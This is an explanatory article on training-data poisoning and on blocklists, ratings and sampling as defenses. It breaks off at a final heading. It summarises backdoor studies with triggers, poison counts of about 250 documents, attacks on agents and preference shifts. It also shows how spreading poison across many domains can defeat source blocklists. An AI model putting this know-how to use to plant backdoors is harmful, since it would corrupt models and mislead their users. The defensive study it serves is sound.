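# Excluding untrusted websites from AI training data as a defense against poisoning

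## How web text reaches a training set and how blocklists work

Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, largely on text from the web. Anyone can publish there, so some of this data is poisoned or low-integrity. Poisoned data is text that someone places to change the behavior of a model trained on it. Low-integrity data is text that is false, machine-made or careless, whether or not its author had a model in mind.

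A developer can keep such text out in two ways. Source exclusion removes every document from a website with a bad reputation, without examining the documents. Document-level detection evaluates each document by its text. Source exclusion requires either a blocklist, which lists the sources to refuse, or a stricter allowlist, which lists the only sources to accept. Mail servers have used public blocklists since 1997, and French schools have used blocklists to filter the web for more than twenty years, so there is a long record of how they fail.

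### From a web page to a training set

A page on a small gardening site will most likely reach an AI developer through Common Crawl, a nonprofit that copies a large sample of the web about once a month and gives the copies away. Each release is called a crawl snapshot and holds the pages as they stood in those weeks. *June 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026), from Common Crawl, lists 2.10 billion pages from 33.6 million registered domains, or some 60 pages per domain. A registered domain is the part of an address that somebody pays for, such as example.org. Common Crawl announced that the November 2026 snapshot has 2.2 billion pages. Developers often pool many snapshots. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on the open model Olmo 3, describes a dataset built from 104 snapshots going back to 2013, which together hold 252.6 billion documents.

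Developers usually apply the source list next, before any software has processed the page's text. Penedo, Malartic and colleagues (2023), in *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM*, removed every page whose web address matched a blocklist of 4.6 million domains, and then also scored addresses for suspect words. The same step dropped Wikipedia and the scientific archive arXiv, because the developers expected to combine their dataset with curated collections that already included such material. A site's place on an exclusion list therefore doesn't always mean that developers objected to it.

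The remaining filtering decisions depend on each page's text. Extraction software strips out menus, advertisements and footers. A small program then guesses the language. For RefinedWeb, Penedo and colleagues kept a page only if the top guess scored at least 0.65. Rules of thumb, which developers call heuristics, then remove pages that are extremely short or long, consist mostly of symbols, or repeat the same lines. Penedo and colleagues also cut stray lines such as social-media counters, and discarded any page that lost more than 5% of its text that way. By this point, 23% of the original documents were left.

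Many developers add a quality classifier, a small model that scores how closely a page resembles examples of good text. RefinedWeb's developers did not use one because they feared it would introduce bias. *FLUX* (Gowtham, Rupesh and colleagues, 2026) reports that the classifier in DCLM, a public pipeline that others use for comparison, was trained on synthetic assistant data and a collection of plain-language explanations. The Olmo 3 developers used quality scores to sort pages within each topic, discarded the lowest 40% and repeated the best ones up to seven times. A high score can therefore multiply a poisoned page's weight in training.

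Deduplication, which can run before or after the classifier, keeps one copy of each set of identical or nearly identical pages. In Olmo 3, it cut 38.7 billion documents to 9.7 billion. The remaining text goes into training, where an algorithm adjusts the model's weights (its internal numbers) to make the model better at predicting the next piece of text.

The list removes little compared with the other steps. In Olmo 3, a filter on banned words in web addresses removed 0.9% of the documents, while the length rules alone removed about 40%. *CuraWeb* (2026), which describes an English dataset, reports that an extended list of spam and adult domains removed 5.5%. Gowtham and colleagues lost 0.26% of their tokens (words or pieces of words). None of these numbers measures protection against poisoning, since the lists mainly target pornography and spam.

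Blocklists are fast. Filtering by address took under 2% of the processing time in Olmo 3, while checking for repetition within documents took 31%. Classifiers that read the text vary widely in speed. When Gowtham and colleagues timed two kinds on 100 billion tokens, a light one that counts words and short word sequences took 30 minutes, and BERT, a small language model that takes context into account, took 1,290 minutes. So the text filters that run over the whole web are mostly simple ones that check language, layout and resemblance to good prose, and developers did not build them to find tampering. Some pipelines include more checks. The one in *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) blocks known malicious domains by address, but also uses a BERT-based safety classifier and a set of document scores, including one for factual accuracy.

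The order of the steps varies, and it can change a blocklist's effect. *FineWeb2* (2025), like RefinedWeb, applies the blocklist before text extraction. The CuraWeb developers removed exact duplicates first and then applied their blocklist. Suppose a spam site on the blocklist has copied the apple-tree page word for word. Applying the blocklist first removes the spam copy and leaves the original. If deduplication comes first and keeps the spam copy instead of the original, the blocklist then removes the spam copy, and the dataset loses the text.

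A pipeline can also filter text without a source list. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) reports that C4, an older web dataset, relies on rules about individual lines and a list of blocked words. The word list is a crude document-level filter. It rejected about half the pages in one collection because they discuss sexual selection, a topic in evolutionary biology.

### From a sender's address to a bounced email

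A DNSBL is a blocklist that mail servers query through the domain name system, which translates names such as example.org into numeric addresses. The first public DNSBL appeared in 1997, and by 2012 there were more than 700, according to *Overview of Best Email DNS-Based List (DNSBL) Operational Practices* (Lewis and Sergeant, 2012).

When a machine tries to deliver an email, the recipient's mail server checks the machine's numeric address (IP address) against a blocklist before accepting the content. The server reverses the four numbers in the address, appends the list's name and looks up the result as though it were an ordinary domain. *DNS Blacklists and Whitelists* (Levine, 2010) gives the example of 192.0.2.99, which becomes `99.2.0.192.bad.example.com`. If the address is on the list, the lookup returns 127.0.0.2, which has the form of a network address but by convention means "listed".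 Some lists use several codes. Spamhaus, the most widely used provider, returns 127.0.0.4 for machines infected with malware. If the address is not on the list, the lookup finds no such domain, and the server accepts the message.

When a lookup finds a match, the server typically refuses the message, and the sender receives a non-delivery report, or bounce. The list can include a short reason for each entry, which mail servers often use as the error message. Lewis and Sergeant point out that an administrator may instead count a listing as one factor in a score, and that the administrator is responsible for the result either way, because a list has no effect unless someone chooses to query it.

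Bounces also show outsiders who uses which list. *HADES Attack*, a paper by Li, Lu and colleagues for the 2025 NDSS security symposium, examined 190 million bounces that the Chinese mail provider Coremail received over 15 months in 2022 and 2023. Servers for 307,244 domains named a DNSBL in their refusals, and over 90% of those domains used Spamhaus. Of the 100 domains that received the most mail, 53 used a DNSBL, and all 53 used Spamhaus. Among the top 10,000, the share was 46%. These are lower bounds, because some servers refuse mail without naming the list.

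About 95% of the domains relied on a single DNSBL. To test the effect of a listing directly, the researchers deliberately got their own experimental server listed by Spamhaus and sent messages from it to 15 popular mail providers. Seven rejected more than 99% of the messages. Because so many servers rely on one provider, a single wrong entry can block a sender's messages to a large share of the world's mail servers.

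### Sources, documents and errors

A source is whatever unit a list uses, usually a registered domain but sometimes a host (one named part of a domain, such as blog.example.org), an IP address or a single URL. A document is the text of one page in a training set. A false positive is a legitimate source or document that a filter removes, and a false negative is a bad one that it lets through.

The number of errors a filter makes depends on whether they are counted by source or by document. Imagine a crawl of ten websites with 100 pages each. Thirty pages carry poison, 20 of them on a spam site and ten on a popular forum. The blocklist names only the spam site, so the filter removes that site's 100 pages, of which 20 carry poison and 80 are harmless. This produces no false positives when counted by source, because the spam site belongs on the list, but 80 when counted by document. Those 80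 pages are about 8% of the harmless pages in the crawl and 80% of the pages removed, and either figure could loosely be called the false positive rate. The ten poisoned forum pages, a third of the poison, are false negatives.

### A school filter in the training pipeline

UT1, a blocklist from the University of Toulouse, appears often in work on training data. It began as a way to control a campus network. *Le filtrage de la navigation Internet* (2005), a set of slides from the French security association OSSIR, describes an institution of 20,000 people where unwanted sites took up 30% of the bandwidth. The other reasons for filtering were the law, productivity and security. The university's lists held 604,000 entries and grew by 50 to 200 a day. In one week the filter blocked 8,876 requests for adult pages and two for phishing pages, which suggests it was mainly used to block adult content.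 The slides also compare lists with text analysis, and the comparison still applies to training data. A list is fast, simple and easy to correct, but it blocks only what it already contains. Text analysis is slow but can catch unknown pages.

Schools adopted the Toulouse list early. In November 2005 the French education ministry told the Assemblée nationale, in its reply to *Question écrite n° 74873*, that schools had to filter the web and could rely on the list, which it called a "national reference". Users could report pages to add or remove. The ministry still called it the reference in its 2011 reply to *Question écrite n° 96992*. OPNsense's firewall manual *Setup Web Filtering* uses the list as its worked example.

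UT1 is a collection of lists maintained by Fabrice Prigent. According to the notes he distributes with it, the categories include blogs, forums, online games, radio stations, webmail and sites for cheating in exams, as well as adult and phishing sites. Prigent also warns that "mistakes may exist" and asks readers to report them by email. The phishing entries came from SURBL, one of the DNSBL providers in the study by Li and colleagues. A judgment about email could therefore affect what a campus web filter blocks and, through that filter's lists, the choice of training data.

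That last step came when corpus builders needed a free list of adult sites. *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (Abadji, Ortiz Suarez and colleagues, 2022) used UT1's adult category, by then about 3.7 million records, to label pages in OSCAR, a corpus built from Common Crawl. People and robots contributed entries, and Prigent updated the list two or three times a week. Penedo and colleagues drew on UT1 for RefinedWeb after finding popular blogging platforms on commonly used blocklists. Gowtham and colleagues still match registered domains against UT1, and *From Data to Device* (2026), which describes a German model, applies its advertising, malware, phishing and fake-news categories as well as the adult one. Most of UT1's categories cover sites that a pupil or an employee should not open, which is a different criterion from whether a page would do harm in a training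 set. The radio station category, for example, has little bearing on that harm.

### What changes when the filter works on training data

A mail server checks one message at a time and can query the current version of the blocklist. A training filter processes billions of documents in bulk, using whatever copy of the list the developer has, and some of the documents may be more than ten years old.

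The two systems also differ in who notices a mistake. A legitimate sender on a DNSBL gets a bounce, often naming the list, and can ask for delisting (removal of the entry). People behind a web filter also notice mistakes, and in Toulouse they sent in ten requests a week for additions to the whitelist and about one complaint. When a training filter drops the gardening site, nobody tells the owner. The site stays online, its readers see no change, and the developer sees only a slightly smaller dataset. Complaints are one of the main ways mail lists get corrected, but developers who exclude sources from training data can expect few of them.

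Mistakes are also harder to undo. Once a DNSBL removes an entry, the servers that query it can accept the sender's next message. A developer can likewise correct a dataset before training on it. *Apertus* (2025), the report on a Swiss open model, describes how the developers deleted a site's pages from every earlier snapshot in their data, back to 2013, if the site had opted out of AI crawlers. Their reason was consent, but the same method would work for a site that turned out to be hostile. Once a model has learned from a page, adding the site to a blocklist doesn't change the weights, so the developer has to train again without the page or try to correct the model by other means.

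## Deliberately poisoned text and merely unreliable text

Because retraining is expensive, a developer needs to know in advance how much bad text a filter can safely miss, which depends on the type of harm. Some harms grow with the fraction of the training data that is bad, so adding good text reduces them. Others appear once a certain number of bad documents get in, no matter how much good text surrounds them.

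A page of planted medical falsehoods is both poisoned and low-integrity. A training algorithm uses only the text, so a false sentence has the same effect whoever wrote it. Intent matters after filtering, because an attacker who learns that developers exclude a site can move to another one, while the owner of a careless health blog has no reason to.

### Experiments with a fixed number of documents

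Researchers used to describe a poisoning attack by the percentage of the training data the attacker controlled. By that measure, large models are fairly safe, because even 0.1% of a huge dataset is more text than most attackers could place. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this assumption by holding the number of poisoned documents fixed while the models and datasets grew.

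They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each model got about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using compute efficiently, and the researchers also trained models of the two smaller sizes on half and twice that amount. The datasets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset at random positions and trained every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

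The backdoor was supposed to make a model write gibberish after a trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise. Each poisoned document had an ordinary opening, then the trigger, then random tokens. The researchers measured success by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict, as gibberish is. They had each model continue 300 test prompts with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of the outputs. An increase of more than 50 meant the text was visibly broken.

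With 250 documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed. The 250 documents contained 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training data for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model. The attack worked just as well on the larger model, although the poisoned share of its data was less than a twentieth as large.

Smaller experiments showed the same pattern for other behaviors. The researchers resumed the training of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Success depended on how many poisoned examples the model had processed, and hardly changed whether they made up 0.1% or 5% of the data. The pattern also held in fine-tuning, a shorter round of training on chosen examples. GPT-3.5 Turbo needed 50 to 90 poisoned examples to switch language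 more than 80% of the time, whether the dataset held 1,000 examples or 100,000.

Souly and colleagues point out that larger models learn from fewer examples, which could offset the extra clean text. The trigger's rarity probably matters too. Ordinary pages don't contain it, so clean text doesn't teach the model a different response to it.

These models had not gone through realistic post-training, the stage that turns a raw model into a chatbot. In a small simulation of that stage, the researchers trained the models that had learned to switch to German to answer in English instead. This nearly removed the backdoor from Pythia, and 50 to 100 examples weakened it considerably in GPT-3.5 Turbo.

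### Which effects survive, and which need more poison

In *Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2025) put poisoned models through a fuller version of post-training. They first trained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens each, of which 0.1% was poison. They then trained the models on good answers and on human preferences between pairs of answers.

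Three of the four attacks survived safety training. The gibberish backdoor still worked on up to 100% of prompts with the trigger. Another backdoor made models repeat confidential instructions, and in models with more than a billion parameters it leaked more than a handwritten attack on clean models did. The third attack used no trigger and shifted the models' preferences, for example between HP and Epson printers, or made them say that California is larger than Texas. The fourth, a backdoor meant to unlock harmful answers, failed, but not because of safety training. Even before that training, the poisoned models could not reliably give coherent answers to harmful requests.

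Every model in this experiment trained on the same 100 billion tokens, so the results can't show whether an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents or on their share of the training data. They are consistent with a fixed number, though. Zhang and colleagues tried lower poisoning rates for the gibberish attack, which clearly worked down to 0.001%, or a million tokens. That is about 600 documents of the length Souly and colleagues used. About 60 documents were not clearly enough.

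Harder behaviors need far more poisoned text. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to make AI agents, which carry out tasks on a computer, download and run an attacker's program. They counted a test prompt as a success if at least one of 32 attempts worked. At a poison rate of 0.1%, the attack on their largest model, with 4 billion parameters, succeeded on 92.7% of prompts when the trigger was a file path containing a company's name, and on 10.5% when it was a rare string of characters. The effect survived post-training and left ordinary benchmark scores unchanged. With 250 poisoned documents, however, the attack never succeeded at any model size they tested.

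Document length doesn't explain the difference. The documents in this study averaged about 200 tokens, so 2,500 of them held slightly more text than Souly's 250. Yet in the 4-billion-parameter model, an attack using 2,500 documents with the rare trigger succeeded on only 1.4% of prompts. A fixed count didn't predict the result either. With the same trigger, 50,000 documents gave success rates of 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8% in models trained on 15 billion, 40 billion and 100 billion tokens. Each figure comes from one training run, so some of the variation may be noise, but the results still give little support for applying the 250-document figure to every attack.

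*Homeopathic Learning* (2026), a study of fine-tuning, reports that when the dataset's size is fixed, the success of a German-language backdoor first rises and then falls as the poisoned fraction grows, so some clean data strengthens the attack. With 1,500 poisoned examples, the peak success rate stayed between 42% and 62% even when the researchers added up to 400,000 clean ones. With 500, too much clean data weakened the backdoor. The attack also had a sharp threshold. Among 100,000 clean examples, 500 poisoned ones worked on the model Qwen3-8B, but 400 did not. The number of poisoned examples can therefore matter more than their share of the data, but the number needed still depends on the model, the behavior and, near the threshold, the amount of clean text.

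### Harm that grows with the share

The clearest harm that depends on the share of bad text in the training data is a general loss of quality. *Scaling Laws Revisited* (2025) starts from a standard formula that predicts a model's error from its number of parameters and training tokens, and adds a term for data quality, because a billion good tokens can improve a model far more than a billion noisy ones. Pages from a content farm do this damage by taking up training that could have gone to better text.

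Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured the damage directly. They trained models of 135 million to 1.3 billion parameters with different shares of corrupted text, then measured perplexity on clean text. The increase roughly followed a power law:

Δ ≈ C·ε^a

Here Δ is the relative rise in perplexity, ε is the poisoned share, C is a constant, and a is an exponent that changes with the model's size and the length of training. In their theory, a starts near 1, then rises in larger models and falls in smaller ones.

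The corrupted text in these runs was made up of chats where a trigger preceded gibberish or French, much like the documents in a backdoor attack. The same kind of text can therefore cause both types of harm. A few hundred documents may install a backdoor with almost no effect on general quality, while a much larger share also makes the model worse at ordinary text.

In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) planted false medical information in a popular training dataset. According to the review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, poisoning 0.001% of the data raised harmful answers to adversarial prompts by 4.8% and left scores on standard language benchmarks unchanged. The team also built a check that compares a model's answers with a database of medical relationships, and it caught 91.9% of the harmful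 ones. The check is applied to answers after training, so it doesn't keep false information out of the dataset.

A share of 0.001% would be 2.6 million tokens in Souly's largest dataset, about six times as much text as the 250 documents held. The false text could also have come from careless authors. Eric Oermann, whose team ran the study, told NYU Langone that language models "heavily rely on unverified training data", which leaves them vulnerable to poor information as well as to attacks.

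In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) planted text favoring one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus, and measured how often a model preferred the favored name. Their results can be used to compare the effect of the poisoned share of the training data with the effect of the number of poisoned tokens. Each model trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, so that number can be calculated from the share and the model's size. The table gives the shift in preference, in percentage points relative to a clean model, for two of their five model sizes before any instruction tuning (training to follow requests).

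| Poisoned share | 65 million parameters: poisoned tokens | Shift | 709 million parameters: poisoned tokens | Shift |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.001% | 26,000 | 3.0 | 280,000 | 11.1 |
| 0.01% | 260,000 | 9.5 | 2.8 million | 17.6 |
| 0.1% | 2.6 million | 18.6 | 28 million | 20.7 |

The same share has quite different effects in the two models, while similar numbers of poisoned tokens have similar effects. About 270,000 tokens moved the small model by 9.5 points and the large one by 11.1. Model size varies along with dataset size, so this doesn't prove that the count is the cause, but it suggests that a false or one-sided claim can behave more like a backdoor than like general noise. If so, a medical myth that thousands of careless sites repeat could also do harm that depends on the number of repetitions rather than their share of the data, even though nobody planted it.

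In the larger models, most of this shift disappeared after instruction tuning. With 1.3 billion parameters and a 0.1% share, the shift fell from 19.0 points to 2.6. But Zhang and colleagues found a consistent bias after post-training in models of up to 7 billion parameters, so it is unclear from the two studies how well such preferences last.

### How much a filter may miss

Suppose a filter removes 90% of the bad text and none of the good. If harm depends on the share of bad text and follows the power law above with exponent a, the remaining harm is 0.1^a of the original. That is a tenth if the exponent is 1, a hundredth if it is 2, and about a third if it is 0.5. The filter therefore prevents at least 90% of the harm when the exponent is 1 or more.

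False positives reduce this benefit. If 1% of a dataset is bad, removing 90% of the bad text cuts the bad share to about 0.1%. If the filter also removes half of the good text, the bad share is about 0.2%.

The rule is different when harm depends on the number of poisoned documents. Suppose an attacker places N poisoned documents, the filter catches a fraction r of them, and the attack needs K to succeed. The attack fails only if N(1 − r) is smaller than K, so the filter has to catch more than 1 − K/N of the documents. If K is 250 and N is 5,000, that is more than 95%. A filter that catches 90% lets 500 through, twice as many as the attack needs. To get down to 100, the number that failed in Souly's experiments, it would have to catch 98%.

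| Documents placed | Left after 90% removed | Left after 99% removed | Left after 99.9% removed |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1,000 | 100 | 10 | 1 |
| 5,000 | 500 | 50 | 5 |
| 50,000 | 5,000 | 500 | 50 |

Five thousand documents would be about 0.0002% of the 2.1 billion pages in one Common Crawl snapshot. Some of them could be on reputable sites, since comment injection and projects such as Poison Fountain can put poison there. Hu and colleagues conclude that filters need "near-perfect recall", meaning that they must catch almost every bad document.

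The average catch rate can also mislead for source exclusion, because blocking a domain removes all its pages at once. Suppose a blocklist has a 90% chance of including any given hostile domain. If all 5,000 documents are on one domain, the attacker has a 10% chance of getting them through. If they are spread over 100 domains with 50 pages each, and the list catches each domain independently, about ten domains get through on average. The attack needs only five, and the chance that at least five get through is about 98%, even though the blocklist is equally accurate in both cases.

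The figure of 250 documents comes from an easy attack with a rare trigger, so partial filtering may help more against harder behaviors. In Hu's study, cutting the poisoning rate from 0.1% to 0.01%, equivalent to removing 90% of the poison, lowered the rare trigger's success from 20.0% to 0.8% of prompts, with a single run at each rate. An attacker who can try many times may still benefit from a 0.8% success rate. Some deliberate attacks, such as Phantom Transfer, also depend on the poisoned share of the training data. But a developer who doesn't know which attack to expect has to plan for one that needs only a small number of documents.

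### Satire, advertising, content farms and propaganda

A satirical article states falsehoods on purpose, but it is not poisoned, because its author wants to amuse people and is not trying to manipulate a model. It still counts as low-integrity data because its statements are literally false, even if the writing is careful. A model is more likely to learn those statements as fact when text extraction removes the menu or footer that identifies the site as satire. A filter could aim to keep that label with the text, and missing some articles would be acceptable. Excluding every satirical site would remove good prose and examples of irony from the training data.

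An advertiser's praise of its own product is poisoned text if the company wrote it so that chatbots would recommend the product, even if every sentence is true. If the company wrote it to persuade customers, it is ordinary marketing, and it is low-integrity data only if it is false or careless. No document-level detector can tell the two apart from one page, because the wording may be identical. The printer comparisons in Zhang's experiment show why a company might try this kind of poisoning. A filter can sensibly limit how many near-copies of one recommendation enter the dataset. The amount of other text on the subject probably matters too, since a few hundred pages might be most of what a crawl contains about an obscure printer. Graf and colleagues make a similar point about languages with little text online, where an attacker could more easily saturate the supply.

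A content farm that publishes machine-written recipes for advertising money produces low-integrity data without trying to influence AI. Source exclusion suits this case well because the harm comes mainly from the volume of these pages, and they fill whole domains. Missing a tenth of the farms is tolerable unless many of them copy the same dangerous claim, such as a wrong drug dose. The number of surviving copies may then matter more than the farms' share of the dataset.

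State propaganda may be written both to persuade people directly and to change models trained on it. Graf and colleagues describe an attacker who uses a future model to reach its users, so the two aims can be parts of one plan. Propaganda written with both aims is poisoned data, because the definition doesn't require that changing a model be the only purpose. Where it is false, it is also low-integrity data. Propaganda written only for human readers is not poisoned, even if a crawler collects it.

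The Pravda network, a large group of pro-Russian news sites, is a prominent example of a suspected effort to publish propaganda for web crawlers to collect. Excluding such sites can remove a great deal of text at once, but their operators can open new ones. Pages that the filter misses may provide most of what the model learns about a minor official or a small town, whereas a widely covered war is also described in a large body of other reporting. A developer should therefore count the remaining pages that repeat a given claim, as well as measure the percentage of the network that the filter removed.

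## What a source's reputation measures, and the argument for using it

A developer who wants to exclude the Pravda network or a content farm usually blocks its domains based on the source's reputation, without examining every page. A reputation is an existing judgment of the source, often made for another purpose. It may rest on observed abuse, human ratings, links from other sites, or a sample of the source's pages. These kinds of evidence measure different things, so a site can rate well on one and poorly on another.

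### Observed abuse

Email blocklists mostly record what a domain has done to other people. Spamhaus calculates a domain's reputation from "a wide range of observed domain behaviors", according to its description of its list, *Domain Blocklist (DBL)*. The list covers domains that appear in bulk email, phishing, fraud and malware distribution, along with others that look suspicious under rules of thumb. Spamhaus can list some domains before they do any harm, because the way an owner sets up a domain can itself look suspicious. Mail servers check the sender's domain and the links in each message against the list.

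Spamhaus also lists hijacked domains, which are legitimate domains that an intruder has taken over. A mail server should refuse links to a hijacked gardening site for as long as the intruder controls it. A training filter that applied the same entry would also drop the gardening articles published before the takeover. Spamhaus advertises "extremely low false positives", but this claim is about email filtering and doesn't cover good pages lost from a training set.

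For poisoning, the larger problem is that Spamhaus may have no abuse to observe, because someone who publishes pages only for crawlers to collect doesn't need to send spam or host malware. Its list would catch such a site only if the owner also used the site for ordinary abuse, or set it up the way spammers do.

### Ratings of news sites

Several organizations pay people to judge how trustworthy news sites are. NewsGuard, a company, scores sites from 0 to 100 on nine criteria of credibility and transparency. Media Bias/Fact Check, an independent website, rates them for factual accuracy and political bias. *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets* (Lin, Lasser and colleagues, 2023) compared these two sets of ratings with four others. The six sets covered 11,520 domains, of which NewsGuard had rated 8,178 and Media Bias/Fact Check 3,216.

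The six sets of ratings mostly agreed about which sites were better. Correlations between pairs of sets ranged from 0.32 to 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement. Some of this agreement is automatic, because one set, the Iffy index of unreliable sources, consists of sites that Media Bias/Fact Check had rated low. But the raters used different criteria, and Ad Fontes Media worked from individual articles, each scored by at least three analysts with different political views. The agreement is therefore decent evidence that news sites differ in their standards.

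Lin and colleagues then combined the ratings into one score from 0 to 1. They used a statistical model to fill in the many missing ratings and took the single dimension that explained about 68% of the variation. They left NewsGuard out of the published score because its license doesn't allow aggregates. The table shows some of the original ratings, rescaled to the same range, next to the combined score.

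| Site | Media Bias/Fact Check | Ad Fontes Media | Professional fact-checkers | Combined score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| USA Today | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| New York Times | 0.83 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| Common Dreams | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.03 | 0.54 |
| Fox News | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| Breitbart | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Before It's News | 0.42 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.06 |

The raters agree much less about where to set the cutoff that a blocklist needs. NewsGuard used to advise that a site scoring below 60 generally failed basic standards, and many researchers have adopted that cutoff. Applied to the other sets, it would exclude 80% of the sites the fact-checkers rated but only 29% of those Ad Fontes Media rated. Part of this gap comes from the choice of sites, since 40 of the fact-checkers' 60 were hyperpartisan or fake news sites. But researchers also choose different cutoffs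 for the same score and the same sites. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (2025) splits the combined score at 0.5, which makes Fox News a high-quality source. *Network Information Enhances Unreliable News Domain Detection* (2026) uses cutoffs of 0.33 and 0.66, which make Fox News questionable.

A rating also applies equally to every page on a site. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that sites rarely, if ever, publish content of uniform quality, and that low-rated sites often reprint articles from better ones such as the Associated Press. Removing a reprint from a training set loses little if the original is still there.

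A harder limit is that many sites have no score. In the study of AI search systems, 71.5% of the news domains they cited had a combined score. *Auditing Google's Search Algorithm* (2024) found scores for only 40.9% of the British and American sources in its sample, though these supplied 71.6% of the results. It left most Brazilian sources out of that part of the analysis because it lacked data on them. Raters evidently start with popular sites in rich English-speaking countries. All 11,520 scored domains would make up at most one in 2,900 of the registered domains in the June 2026 Common Crawl snapshot. Unrated sites include both the gardening site and a site that an attacker registered last month.

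### Position in the link graph

Links can supply a reputation for sites that nobody has rated. In 2004 Zoltán Gyöngyi, Hector Garcia-Molina and Jan Pedersen proposed TrustRank, a method for finding web spam. People check a small set of sites, and an algorithm then passes trust along the links from the good ones, reducing it at each step. The method assumes that good sites rarely link to spam.

Newer methods use a model trained to predict a site's human rating from its links. In *Detection and Discovery of Misinformation Sources using Attributed Webgraphs*, Carragher, Williams and Carley (2022) took ratings mainly from Media Bias/Fact Check. For each site, they collected 24 attributes, such as the number of university sites linking to it, along with the ten most important sites linking to it and the ten most important sites it linked to. On a standard test set of 137 political sites, the method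 reached an F1 score of 0.96, where 1 means no false alarms or misses. No single attribute explains this result. The share of incoming links from .edu addresses, for example, had a correlation of only 0.09 with reliability.

The method never examines a page's text, so it works in any language, and fluent machine-written prose doesn't affect the result. But the main dataset excluded every site with fewer than 10,000 incoming links, because most dead and abandoned domains have fewer than that. A new site set up to poison training data would too. Site owners can also manufacture links. Carragher and colleagues used this against them by looking for networks of sites that exist mainly to promote others, and then checking which news sites those networks promoted.

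Kondrup, Sabry and colleagues (2025), in *CrediBench*, applied the idea to all of Common Crawl. Their graph for December 2024 has 45 million domains and a billion links. The two tasks were to predict Lin and colleagues' combined news score and to sort a much larger set of domains into credible and not credible. The best results for each kind of evidence in that month were as follows.

| Evidence | Correctly sorted | Average error in the news score (0 to 1) |
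|---|---:|---:|
| None (a constant guess) | 53.0% | 0.167 |
| Links only | 68.9% | 0.128 |
| Text only | 72.8% | 0.118 |
| Links and text | 83.6% | 0.111 |
| Links and text over several months | 85.0% | 0.107 |

Links carry information, but not enough to exclude a site safely, because a filter that misclassifies 31% of domains would make a poor blocklist. Even with all the evidence combined, the average error in the news score is large enough to move Fox News or Common Dreams across a cutoff of 0.5.

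In the same study, Kondrup and colleagues tested whether different kinds of bad site resemble each other. They drew 649,825 of their labels from collections of phishing and legitimate addresses and only 4,818 from lists about misinformation. A model trained only on the phishing data classified 76.4% of the mixed test set correctly. One trained only on the misinformation data got 47.1%, worse than always guessing the same label. The comparison isn't fair, because the second model had far fewer examples and phishing data dominated the test. Still, the results give little reason to expect that a general credibility score learned from one kind of abuse will identify sites that poison training data. Nobody has yet published a large set of such sites to train on.

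Asking a chatbot doesn't fill the gap either. When the researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-5-mini only a domain name, it returned no rating for 20% to 40% of the domains, almost always because it lacked information about them. Web search cut this to about 5%, but accuracy on the sorting task rose only from 52.8% to 54.4%. Stronger models have appeared since, but they too can find little about a site with no history.

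### Sampling a source's pages

The most direct way to judge a source is to examine some of its pages. China requires companies that offer generative AI to the public to do this, and it has revised the rule twice. In October 2023 the country's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, proposed that developers blacklist any source if more than 5% of its content was "illegal and unhealthy information" (*Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)*, 2023).

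The final text, TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), kept the 5% limit but replaced the blacklist with two checks. A developer must assess a source before collecting from it, and must not collect if the share is over 5%. After collection, the developer must check again, and must not train on the source if it fails. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, *Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), has applied since November 2025. It specifies that both checks use random samples, which people, keyword searches or classifiers may examine. It also defines a source as a domain name, a data provider, an open dataset "or the like".

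The clause sets no sample size, and small samples are unreliable near the limit. If a developer examines 100 pages and rejects the source when more than five are bad, a site with 4% bad pages, which should pass, has a 21% chance of failing, and one with 8% has an 18% chance of passing. Larger samples reduce both errors, but the June 2026 snapshot has only about 60 pages per domain, so a sample of 100 would cover all of a typical site, and sampling would save work only on large sources.

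The bigger problem with poisoned data is the limit itself. A forum with 100,000 pages could contain 250 poisoned documents, the number used in Souly's experiments, and its poisoned share would be 0.25%, well below the rule's 5% limit. The developer would accept the forum even if the sample measured that share exactly. But the standard also requires developers to filter all training data by content and regularly inspect their models for backdoors.

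A test for "illegal and unhealthy" content is also different from a test for false or poisoned content. The 2025 standard lists 31 types of risk, and the 5% rule mainly counts 29 of them. The other two concern grossly inaccurate and unhelpful content in sensitive services such as medical information. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) translated a companion draft, *Cybersecurity Technology—Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training*, and points out in an accompanying note that "safety" there includes censoring criticism of Communist Party rule. Such a test could exclude a careful news site and admit a site full of planted printer recommendations.

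Sampling still has an advantage over the other evidence because it uses the text that a model would learn from. A developer can draw the sample from the same crawl snapshot as the training data, so the judgment fits the source as it was when the crawler visited. A link score or an abuse record may come from another year.

### Blocklists, allowlists and scores

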